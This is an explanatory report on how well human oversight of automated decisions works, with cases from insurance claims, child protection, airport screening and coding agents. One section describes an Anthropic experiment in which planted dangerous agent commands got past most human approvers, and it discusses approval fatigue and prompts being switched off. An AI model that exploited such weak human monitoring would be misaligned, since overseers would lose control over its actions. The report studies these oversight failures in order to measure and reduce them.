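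Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". The 1.2 seconds is probably the time spent on a batch divided by the number of claims in it, and doctors may not have spent even one second looking at any individual claim. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had handled.

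Cigna replied that the story was full of errors. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, matches codes without AI, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Patients have already been treated by then, and their doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code. Cigna also says its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. When ProPublica asked whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, the company said this was "incorrect" but declined to elaborate.

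Even if Cigna's description of the software is accurate, it doesn't make the review meaningful. The doctor's signature adds nothing if a denial depends only on whether two codes match, because the software has already checked that, and 1.2 seconds is far too short if the denial depends on medical judgement. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose claim for a $350 vitamin D test went through PxDx, lost a first appeal because no earlier record showed a deficiency. An independent reviewer then read the medical record and found that the test had been necessary.

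The review ratio for PxDx depends on what counts as a review. If software pays 94% of the claims and a doctor signs off on the other 6%, the ratio is 6% when a signature counts as a review. It is close to zero if a review requires opening the patient's file and the former employees are right. Appeals would reveal few of the mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

Two Cigna members sued the company in a federal court in California in 2023. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, reports that Cigna denied one member's claim for an ultrasound and the other's claim for a vitamin D test. According to The Hospitalist, they argue that Cigna broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. In March 2025 the court dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the reviews had been adequate.

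Cigna's doctors also handled requests for approval before treatment. A ProPublica article republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP reports that company dashboards in early 2022 listed a handling time of four minutes for these requests, 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds. Even four minutes may be too short, since Day, who used to work at Cigna, recalled colleagues complaining that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

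### Approving an AI agent's commands

AI agents that write software provide a large amount of data on override rates. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can run commands and change files on a user's computer, and until recently it asked permission first by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests, which is an override rate of 3%. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, quotes an earlier approval rate of 93%.

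In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands by reflex, which it calls "approval fatigue." It notes that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. The approval rate for commands doesn't by itself show that users approve by reflex, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. The higher rejection rate for plans isn't conclusive either. Users may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a safe plan because they want something else.

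*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes an experiment that measured the missing detection rate. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced a routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after more than 50 requests. A separate AI classifier, which checks commands in the background, blocked 89%.

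The testers worked in isolated environments, so they had less to lose than someone working with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that its classifier could replace the prompts. A fair comparison would need the share of harmless commands that the classifier and the testers each blocked. Still, a detection rate of 13.6% is low enough to support Anthropic's suspicion about reflexive approval, which the 97% figure alone could not.

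The experiment also changes how to interpret the 3% of requests that users reject. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and users stopped 13.6% of those, fewer than one rejection in 200 would concern a dangerous command. Users would make nearly all the other rejections for different reasons, such as preferring another tool. An override rate can therefore seem adequate even if people catch very few of the errors that matter most.

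The 97% also covers only the requests that users saw. According to the same blog post, users started a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off, and 43% of active users had given the agent broad standing permissions, such as permission to run any Python program. The approval rate excludes commands that ran without a prompt in these ways, but a review ratio should include them in its denominator.

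People switch to automatic approval more often as they gain experience with an AI agent. Blockchain News, citing a study Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that new users let the agent work without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes experienced users as not intervening much more often, presumably because the increase is only four percentage points.

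Suppose that sessions contain equal numbers of actions, and that people approve each action individually unless they have switched to automatic approval. The review ratio then falls from about 80% for new users to under 60% for experienced ones. This drop may reflect a move from approving each action (being in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being on the loop), rather than less supervision. If experience has taught users where the agent tends to fail, their system awareness may have grown while the ratio fell.

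The figures also have less favourable explanations. Someone who approves each command can reject a bad one, but someone who has switched off the prompts has to interrupt the agent, so part of the increase may come from the change of method. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which the agent makes more mistakes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's study, notes that some of the shift towards automatic approval may simply reflect people changing the default settings to suit themselves.

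The 9% interruption rate is ambiguous because, like any override rate, it can rise either because people catch a larger share of mistakes or because the agent makes more of them. To find out whether experienced users supervise better, Anthropic would have to examine the agent's mistakes in their sessions, including those nobody interrupted.

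## How far the cockpit findings apply to office work

Most of the research on automation surprise and lost awareness comes from cockpits, cars, control rooms and laboratories. Anyone who uses it to explain what happens in a claims office is arguing by analogy, roughly as follows:

- Office reviewers do the same kind of task as pilots. They watch a machine that is usually right and step in when it goes wrong.
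- They have the same mental limits.
- Office software behaves like cockpit automation. It can change what it does without a command from the person watching it, and with little sign that anything has changed.
- Office reviewers will therefore miss its errors, and lose track of it, much as pilots do.

The conclusion follows only if the two settings share whatever causes the failures, and the premises are not equally sound.

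### Testing the premises

The premise about mental limits is the safest to apply to office work. Airlines select their pilots carefully and test them regularly, and the pilots in the eye-tracking study knew that researchers were recording them. If even these pilots have limited attention, claims handlers probably do too. The same limits affect people who work at screens, such as radiologists, who miss more cancers when cancers are rare. But these limits matter only when the work strains attention, and reviewing files may strain it less than flying does.

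The cockpit research applies more directly to office supervisors with live dashboards than to reviewers. Like a pilot, such a supervisor monitors a process that continues whether or not anyone is looking, whereas a reviewer judges separate files. The review ratio, however, counts only cases that someone examined.

Tasks also differ in whether anyone can know the right answer. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, which have a right answer to find. Forecasting experiments have more often found algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a machine's advice after seeing it make mistakes. Deciding whether a pipe burst before insurance cover began is a diagnostic task, while deciding whether a borrower will repay is a forecast. A reviewer who refuses a loan against good advice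 will never find out that the advice was good. In lending and hiring, people may therefore rely on the software too little, a danger that cockpit research pays less attention to.

The premise about the machine applies fairly well to office work, because an office system's current rules, thresholds and model version are all modes. A cockpit display shows each mode change, but a claims reviewer's screen may look the same before and after an update.

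### Eight differences

Even where the premises hold, the settings differ in ways that could strengthen or weaken particular findings.

| Feature | Cockpit | Claims office | Office compared with cockpit | Finding affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Seconds or minutes | Reviewers can often set a case aside | Safer, unless quotas are tight | People discover surprises too late to recover |
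| Process | One continuous flight | Separate files | Safer for single cases, worse for patterns | Loss of system awareness |
| Feedback | The plane soon strays from its path | Weeks later, or never | Mostly worse | The machine's behaviour reveals the surprise |
| Reversibility | A crash is final | The office can reconsider and repay | Safer, if the error comes to light | Harm from each missed error |
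| Training | Licences and simulator practice | Varies widely | Usually worse | Gaps in understanding |
| Error frequency | Dangerous failures are very rare | 3% of decisions in the example | Safer | Prevalence effect |
| Independent evidence | Other instruments, the view outside | Invoices, phone calls, the customer | Safer only if reviewers use it | Automation bias |
| Power to refuse | Pilots can switch automation off | Depends on the employer | Often worse | Whether people correct the errors they recognise |

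A claims reviewer who is unsure about a file can ask a colleague and return to it later, but some office work allows much less time. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, alerts expire after a limited time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with a background in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every test, a review ratio of 100%, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as working out the AI's strengths and weaknesses and using them to find points it had wrongly awarded. The workshops were small and recorded how people felt about each approach, not how many errors it caught.

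Slow feedback is probably the office's greatest disadvantage. It soon becomes obvious when a plane fails to descend, but customers who receive too much money seldom complain. Suppose that 100 of the claims office's 300 monthly errors are wrongful refusals, and that 5% of those customers appeal, the share that Cigna expected. Appeals would then reveal five of the 300 errors. People who supervise programming agents get faster feedback. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that errors in software surface quickly, while legal work needs a qualified person to assess it.

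Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, interviewed 13 professionals who had taken part in the European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending. The professionals said they couldn't judge how their decisions had turned out without feedback on their own performance and the AI's. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

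Being able to reverse an office decision makes a missed error less harmful but doesn't help anyone find it. Office errors also repeat, because a wrong rule affects every matching claim until somebody changes it, whereas a mode error in a cockpit affects one flight. Mild errors can therefore add up to great harm.

Oversight in an office depends partly on whether reviewers have evidence independent of the software. The research institute HIIG describes risk analysts who review unclear credit applications and can allow for things the algorithm overlooks, such as a change in income due to parental benefits, or property that could serve as security. A reviewer who sees only a summary written by the software lacks that advantage. If the summary leaves out the date on the plumber's invoice, even an attentive reviewer will approve the claim.

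### When a threshold moves

A change to the rule that selects cases for review is the closest office counterpart to an unannounced mode change. Suppose the claims office's software gives every claim two scores from 0 to 100, one for inconsistent documents and one for an unusual amount. It flags a claim for review if either score passes a threshold and, for simplicity, no claim passes both thresholds. In March both thresholds are 60. Reviewers spend fifteen minutes on each flagged claim and recognise 80% of the errors in the claims they review.

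On 1 April the supplier raises the threshold for documents to 80 because reviewers were clearing most of those claims. It lowers the threshold for amounts to 50 so that the queue stays the same length, and nobody tells the reviewers about either change.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for inconsistent documents | 1,200 claims, 140 errors | 400 claims, 60 errors |
| Flagged for an unusual amount | 800 claims, 40 errors | 1,600 claims, 60 errors |
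| Review ratio | 20% | 20% |
| Errors that reach a reviewer | 180 | 120 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 144 | 96 |
| Errors in unflagged claims | 120 | 180 |

The reviewers are just as skilled and careful in April, but they correct a third fewer errors because 60 more errors are in claims that nobody opens. The burst-pipe claim is one of those claims. Its score of 70 for inconsistent documents would have sent it to a reviewer in March, but in April the software pays it.

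Reviewers can't discover this by reviewing more carefully, because the evidence is in the 800 claims that no longer reach them. The claims they do see are all of familiar kinds. Each of the 20 reviewers handles 100 claims a month and recognises about seven wrong decisions in March and five in April, a difference that could easily be chance. Some may notice more claims for unusual amounts, but they don't know which claims these replaced.

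Their manager would have nearly as much trouble noticing the change. The total number of corrections falls from 144 to 96, which makes the software look better. Even a random sample of 300 unflagged claims might not reveal the problem, since the expected number of errors rises only from four or five in March to about seven in April. But running March's claims through the April version would make the change obvious, because 800 claims would leave the queue and 800 others would enter it.

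The update meets all three conditions under which Woods and Sarter expect surprises. The system changed without a command from the reviewers, they got almost no feedback, and they didn't know how it chose their cases. The crew of flight 1951 at least had a speed indicator that showed something was wrong. The claims reviewers have more time to recover, but their screens don't show that anything is wrong.

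Some security teams already use a queue of this kind. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes an experiment in which 167 security analysts each sorted 25 emails. In normal use, the AI agent closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts see only those it judges malicious. The researchers told one group of analysts that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The agent also caught 80% of the malicious emails. These figures imply that about a fifth of the emails were malicious and that the agent flagged about a fifth. In normal use, the review ratio for such a queue would be 20%, and one malicious email in five would never reach an analyst. The researchers asked that group to sort the whole queue, so they had a chance to catch errors that analysts would not see in normal use.

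A stable average can also hide a large change in individual results. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models to score applicants to a selective American university from 1 to 10. The models differed only in which years of past admissions they had learned from. They were about equally accurate and had average scores of 5.4822 and 5.4821, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. If the university had replaced one model with the other, a supervisor who watched the average would have seen almost no change.

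The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will hand unusual cases to people. A system may detect that it is very uncertain and still proceed, unless its designers gave it a way to hand the case over. Public descriptions of such systems can nonetheless leave caseworkers to find the faults. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a public register's entry for Avola, a decision-support tool. The entry stresses that caseworkers have the final say, and in practice they have to recognise the tool's errors, including those caused by server faults. A caseworker may well notice if a fault garbles a file on the screen, but not if it stops a file from arriving.

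### Evidence from real desks

One of the most encouraging studies of desk workers uses data from 2015 to 2017. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that scored calls to its child-protection hotline from 1 to 20. Call workers decided which families to investigate. For the riskiest cases, the tool displayed a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. A technical fault then made some scores wrong, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros.

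De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool arrived, and compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. Their judgement was good, as the county went on to offer services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

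The workers were less good at resisting false alarms. They investigated 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the label. This means they did not investigate 43% of the wrongly labelled cases and less than 34% of the correctly labelled ones, a fairly small difference. The 57% is not an error rate, because some of the wrongly labelled families may have needed a visit for reasons the score didn't cover.

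This is better evidence of oversight than an override rate. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), which compares six American systems including Allegheny's, uses the rate at which reviewers reject the algorithm's recommendations to assess whether human oversight is merely nominal. The rejections in Allegheny are evidence of oversight because they were more common when the score was wrong, and the rejection rate alone could not show that.

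Even so, the workers apparently never identified the fault, since De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have detected it if the tool had displayed the information behind each score. They had considerable case awareness but little system awareness, even though they had access to the correct records. The county's totals would not have helped much either, because the share of calls that workers investigated stayed at around 45% after the county adopted the tool, even though the tool changed which calls they chose. The share probably held steady because the county investigated as many calls as it could afford to.

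Several features of the work probably helped. Workers heard the allegation and could look up the family's records. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they could disagree with it, though sometimes only with a supervisor's approval. The study can't show which feature mattered most. It also dates from a time when such tools displayed only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that if the tool had displayed the underlying information, workers might have trusted that display and stopped looking at the original data. Newer software that writes a fluent justification for each recommendation could increase that risk.

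A later field trial in Colorado supports the idea that independent evidence matters. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 children reported to a county's child-protection service between November 2020 and March 2022. For randomly chosen families, teams of about five workers could see a risk score when they decided whether to investigate. The score relied mainly on the family's past contact with the service and did not use the new allegation, which the team read out before looking at the score.

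Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams didn't investigate more families overall or simply choose those with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to things it didn't cover, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. The statistical evidence is modest. The improvement on a combined index of harm, which the researchers had not specified in advance, was 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

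The trial tested whether a score helps people, not whether people catch a machine's errors. Grimon and Mills estimated that workers with the score would outperform the algorithm alone, but they had to model this comparison because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible. The teams also had advantages that a claims reviewer may lack. Five people considered each case after hearing the allegation read aloud, while a claims reviewer may work alone and see the word "pay" before opening the invoice.

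The university admissions study was also a field experiment, in which Lee and colleagues randomly chose which model's score to show admissions officers for each applicant. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The officers evidently didn't follow the score blindly. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the 95% confidence interval extends to an increase of about 1.1 points, so the higher score could have raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The officers may also have avoided the model's mistakes by barely using the scores, rather than by supervising the model.

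Results from experiments outside working offices are more mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments in 2023, with 605 people in the first, 904 in the second and 1,345 civil servants in the third. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers told some of them that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

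That conclusion depends on what automation bias means. The experiments are good evidence against it in this setting if it means trusting a machine more than a person. They show much less if it means accepting advice without looking for evidence, because people could have followed the algorithm and the expert equally uncritically. In the second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from a machine or a person. The civil servants did not do this. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory algorithm, and may have been unusually alert to the problem.

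The European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending ran in summer 2023 with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul and colleagues asked each professional to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay. 460 professionals had no AI, 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

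Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following either AI. But even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. As a result, those with an AI earned no more than those without. The generic AI still influenced their choices, because professionals without an AI tended to favour women, whereas those with the generic AI tended to favour men. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, not automation bias, but it shows that people can ignore most of an AI's useful advice and still adopt its bias.

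*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites research showing that most lenders' overrides of the software's decisions are either no better than random or systematically favour groups that already have an advantage. If so, an office that encouraged its lending staff to overrule the software more often could make its decisions worse. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) concludes from interviews with people who work with high-risk AI that overseers may rely on it too much or miss its mistakes, and that human oversight needs to be combined with other safeguards.

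### Which findings carry over

The finding that people can look at something without understanding it should apply almost fully to office work, because it concerns how people take in information, not what they are operating. The gap between case awareness and system awareness also carries over to offices. It appeared among Allegheny's call workers, who corrected many wrong scores without finding the fault, and among the physicians in the heart-sound trial, most of whom never mentioned that the AI had got worse. The gap may be larger in offices than in cockpits, because offices spread the evidence across many files and people.

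The findings on automation bias apply only partly to office work. The bias seems weaker where people have evidence that the machine lacks, know how to do the job without it and are free to disagree. A reviewer who has three minutes, the software's recommendation and a summary by the same software has no independent evidence, and may also lack the skill or freedom to disagree. That reviewer is probably more like the radiologists who were misled by wrong suggestions than like the call workers in Allegheny. Complacency probably also varies with the job, and should be worst among reviewers who handle other work at the same time. The danger of discovering a surprise too late to recover from it applies to instant payments, but much less to a disputed storm claim.

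There is much less evidence on whether office staff lose awareness as software takes over more of the decision. None of these office studies compared software that advises with software that decides, and the laboratory results on that question are disputed. *Crediting humans*, a study of consumer lending, also notes that there is little empirical understanding of the real conditions that affect decisions in hybrid systems of people and software.

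The lack of data on detection rates is a particular problem. *PixSim* assumes that a fraud analyst takes a median of six minutes per alert, stops 85% of the account takeovers they see but only 55% of the payments that victims were tricked into making, and wrongly refuses 3% of legitimate payments. The difference in detection rates is plausible, because a takeover leaves traces on the device used, while a scam victim authorises the payment. But the simulator's designers found no public source for the review time and did not calibrate the accuracy figures against real analysts. Its estimates of how many analysts a bank needs therefore depend on guesses about their speed and accuracy.

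## Testing reviewers with planted errors and other direct measures

An office can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by putting known errors into their queue and counting how many they recognise. It can also question supervisors about the system and check their answers, much as researchers have long done with pilots and air traffic controllers.

### Asking people what they know

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) normally requires a simulator. Researchers freeze the simulation at an unpredictable moment, hide the display and ask people about the situation. The score is the share of correct answers. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the display stays visible, so researchers mainly measure how quickly people answer. People can therefore do well on SPAM by knowing where to find a fact, while SAGAT also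 requires them to remember it. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate how well they understand the situation and how much attention it demands.

Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) tried all three methods on 12 air traffic control instructors in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*. For SAGAT, a laptop beeped, the simulated traffic froze, and the controller turned away from the radar screen to answer a question. Some questions were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and others about the future, such as whether two flights would get in each other's way. For SPAM, a phone rang and a researcher read out a similar question. The controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up the phone and another four to answer the question.

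In two other simulations, people playing pilots and an assistant made deliberate mistakes, such as repeating an instruction wrongly. The controllers noticed only about half of these mistakes. None of the awareness scores predicted how many mistakes controllers would notice when they worked alone. When they had an assistant, those who had answered more SAGAT questions about the present tended to notice more, but with 12 participants this could easily be chance. Self-ratings were sometimes misleading, since controllers who rated their own understanding higher left more work unfinished.

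*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which summarises 14 earlier reviews, also casts doubt on self-ratings. These ratings mostly correlate weakly or not at all with SAGAT or SPAM scores, and seem to reflect confidence and workload instead. SAGAT has the best supporting evidence, but all of it comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented SAGAT.

One of those reviews, Endsley's, overstated how well awareness predicts performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues pointed out in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020) that Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. The average fell from 0.46 to 0.29 when Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations from 38 of the same papers.

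In 2021 Bakdash and five co-authors published a full meta-analysis of 678 results from 77 papers. The average correlation between situation awareness and performance was 0.26, and the plausible range for individual results ran from −0.15 to 0.60. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 means that about 58% of people with above-average awareness also perform above average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Bakdash and his co-authors concluded that training or displays that improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, calls the association moderate. The two analyses may not disagree much, since researchers often describe a correlation of 0.3 as moderate.

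Awareness can still matter despite a weak correlation, because a poor grasp of a system may do no harm until the system changes. But a supervisor's good answers are not evidence that reviewers catch errors, so an office has to test both awareness and error detection.

### Questions for a supervisor

Office workers can answer such questions at their desks. In a military exercise described in *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, a SAGAT questionnaire popped up on staff officers' monitors twice a day, and the exercise resumed once they had replied. A claims office could do this once a month, on a day the supervisor doesn't know in advance, with questions like these:

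| Question | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Which rules or thresholds changed last month? | The supplier's list of changes |
| Did the share of storm claims refused rise, fall or stay the same? | The office's records |
| On which type of claim does the software make most mistakes? | Claims that an experienced handler has re-examined |
| Which of these ten claims will the software pay? | Running the claims through the software |

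The last question is the hardest to answer by memorising a list, because the supervisor has to work out how the rules apply to new cases. About half of the ten claims should be ones the software refuses. Most claims are valid, so otherwise a supervisor who always answered "pay" would score well. Someone who guesses would then get at least eight right only about 5% of the time.

The supervisor should be able to use the dashboard to answer most questions, as in SPAM. A supervisor doesn't need to remember the refusal rate for storm claims, but one who needs an hour to find it probably doesn't look at it often.

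The supplier may forget to list a change. The office can find such changes by running an earlier month's claims through the current version of the software and comparing the decisions with the original ones. This would have revealed both the storm rule and the new review thresholds in the earlier examples.

Putting the questions to several people also helps. In the storm example, only one analyst knew about the new rule, and this would have helped customers only if the analyst had told someone with the authority to stop the refusals.

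### Planted errors at the airport

A planted error is a decision the office knows is wrong and places in the review queue to see whether reviewers notice it. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were planted errors.

Many airports use planted errors in security screening. Screeners search X-ray images for bombs and guns that almost never appear, so software adds a stored picture of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. This is called threat image projection. The idea is older than airport screening. According to Schwaninger and Wales, who study screeners, the psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

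Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), describe how threat image projection works at one European airport. The software adds a fictional weapon to the X-ray images of about 3% of bags. When a screener suspects a weapon and presses a button, the software immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, it removes the fictional weapon and the screener examines the image again, in case the passenger has packed a real one. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

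Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners over four years. They also had the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fictional weapons were more likely to pass the covert tests. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure how well people detect real ones. However, an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

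### Planting an error in the claims office

An experienced handler creates a planted error by taking an old claim that the office paid correctly, changing the names and addresses, and altering one fact. For example, the handler could move the date of a plumber's invoice to before the policy began and leave the software's recommendation at "pay". A second handler reads the file to confirm that payment would be wrong and that a reviewer could tell this from the documents. They write down the mistake in advance so that nobody can dispute it afterwards.

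One test item isn't enough, because reviewers would soon recognise it. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large library of test items that represent what screeners need to find. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied has about 1,000 images for each type of X-ray machine and replaces at least 10% of them every year.

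Someone outside the review team then releases the planted claims into the normal queue, on random days and to random reviewers. Like airport screeners, the reviewers should know that the office runs tests, but not which claims are tests. If the planted claims enter before the software chooses cases for review, the office also learns what share of them reach a reviewer.

A reviewer catches the planted error only if they stop the payment for the right reason. A reviewer who refuses the burst-pipe claim because the plumber seems expensive has stopped it by luck. The office can also plant correct decisions to see how often reviewers wrongly override them, but it would need hundreds to measure a rate of around 1%, so re-examining real overrides is easier.

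Removing the planted claims safely matters most. Each one carries a mark, hidden from reviewers, that stops the office's systems from paying it or sending letters about it. When the reviewer closes the claim, the software tells the reviewer it was a test, removes it from the queue and excludes it from the month's statistics. At the end of each day, someone accounts for every planted claim. The office should try this process with one claim before it plants 30.

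### What 24 out of 30 shows

Suppose the reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted errors. The detection rate is 80%, but chance alone could have made the result somewhat better or worse. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.8, n is 30 and z is 1.96, so the interval runs from about 63% to 90%. The office that reviews 2,000 targeted claims could plausibly be correcting anywhere from about 113 to 163 errors a month, compared with 144 in the earlier calculation. The office would need around 250 planted errors, or eight months of testing, to narrow the interval to about five percentage points either way.

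Thirty tests are far too few to judge individual reviewers, since each of the 20 gets one or two. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needs about 100 tests per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences and the rest is noise. Researchers recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person being tested. By the standard formula, a reliability of 0.9 would take nearly 400 tests per screener. At 30 tests a month, the claims office would need more than five years to give every reviewer 100. The office should therefore use planted errors to judge its review process, not to set individual bonuses.

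### How planted errors can mislead

Reviewers may catch a planted error because it looks fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 professional screeners examine images from a real airport. In about one image in six, the fictional weapon looked artificial, for example because it lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Screeners had said they sometimes spotted tests this way. But the effect was small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without badly aligned weapons, screeners would have missed 12.8% of the tests instead of 11.7%.

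Tests could be easier to recognise in an office, where a file offers more clues than an X-ray image. A made-up customer may have no earlier claims, or the same plumber may appear in the planted claims every month. A conscientious reviewer might also ring the customer, so the number on the file should reach a colleague who can play the customer. Reviewers may also warn one another about a claim they have recognised as a test.

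Planting errors also makes errors more common, which changes how people review. Airports want this effect, because people miss more of what they rarely see, and a missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary bag search. The trade-off is different for claims. In the earlier signal detection example, reviewers caught about 10 of the 100 errors among 10,000 decisions and wrongly overturned about five correct ones. If the office adds 300 planted errors, nearly 4% of the decisions in the queue are wrong. Reviewers who adjust to this will catch about 27 of the 100 real errors but wrongly overturn about 46 correct decisions. The office would also measure a detection rate of 27%, although the rate without planted errors was 10%. Planting 30 errors would have a much smaller effect.

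If the office doesn't remove a planted claim before acting on the decision, it may pay a made-up claim or send a refusal to a real person whose address it forgot to change. A planted error could also end up in the records that the supplier uses to improve the software. These risks are manageable, but they are a reason to begin with small claims.

The most important limitation is that the office can plant only mistakes that somebody has thought of. Nobody would have planted a wrongful refusal based on the distance to a weather station before the storm rule came to light. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure this gap for software that checks other software, and it works equally well for people:

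ratio = share of the system's own errors that the checker misses ÷ share of planted errors that the checker misses

If reviewers miss 20% of planted errors but 40% of the software's real ones, the ratio of the two miss rates is 2. That could happen if the software's summary leaves out the facts that would expose its mistakes. To calculate the ratio, the office needs another way to find real errors.

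### Blind second review

A blind second review is like the re-examination of a random sample described earlier, except that the experienced handler doesn't see the software's conclusion either. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the software's conclusion before forming a view is no longer independent of it. The handler should also work from the original documents, not the software's summary. When the two conclusions differ, a third person with plenty of time decides which is right.

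This finds real errors, including kinds that nobody expected. It can also give an estimate of the first reviewers' detection rate. If the second handler finds 36 errors and the first reviewers had caught 27 of them, that rate is about 27 ÷ 36, or 75%.

That estimate is too high if some errors are hard for everybody to notice. Suppose there are 60 errors, 30 easy and 30 hard, and both the first reviewers and the handler notice 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each side finds 36 errors, and they have 27 in common. The calculation gives 27 ÷ 36, or 75%, but the true detection rate is 36 ÷ 60, or 60%.

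Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson that found the same problem in 27 independently written computer programs, which failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. People with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. The office can reduce the problem by choosing a second handler with a different background, or by checking some claims against outside evidence, for example by calling the plumber.

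### Working without the software

An office can hide the software's conclusion on a few claims each month and have reviewers decide them alone. This gives reviewers the regular manual work Bainbridge advised and lets the office measure their skill. If their decisions get worse over the years, they are losing the ability to recognize when the software is wrong.

The office can use the same exercise to measure how much the software's advice sways reviewers. It gives half of them a claim with a planted error and the recommendation "pay", and the other half the same claim with no recommendation. If 80% of reviewers catch such errors without the recommendation and 50% catch them with it, the recommendation caused the difference, and the office might do better to show it only after the reviewer has looked at the invoice. The office would need to combine results from many claims to get a clear answer.

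### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

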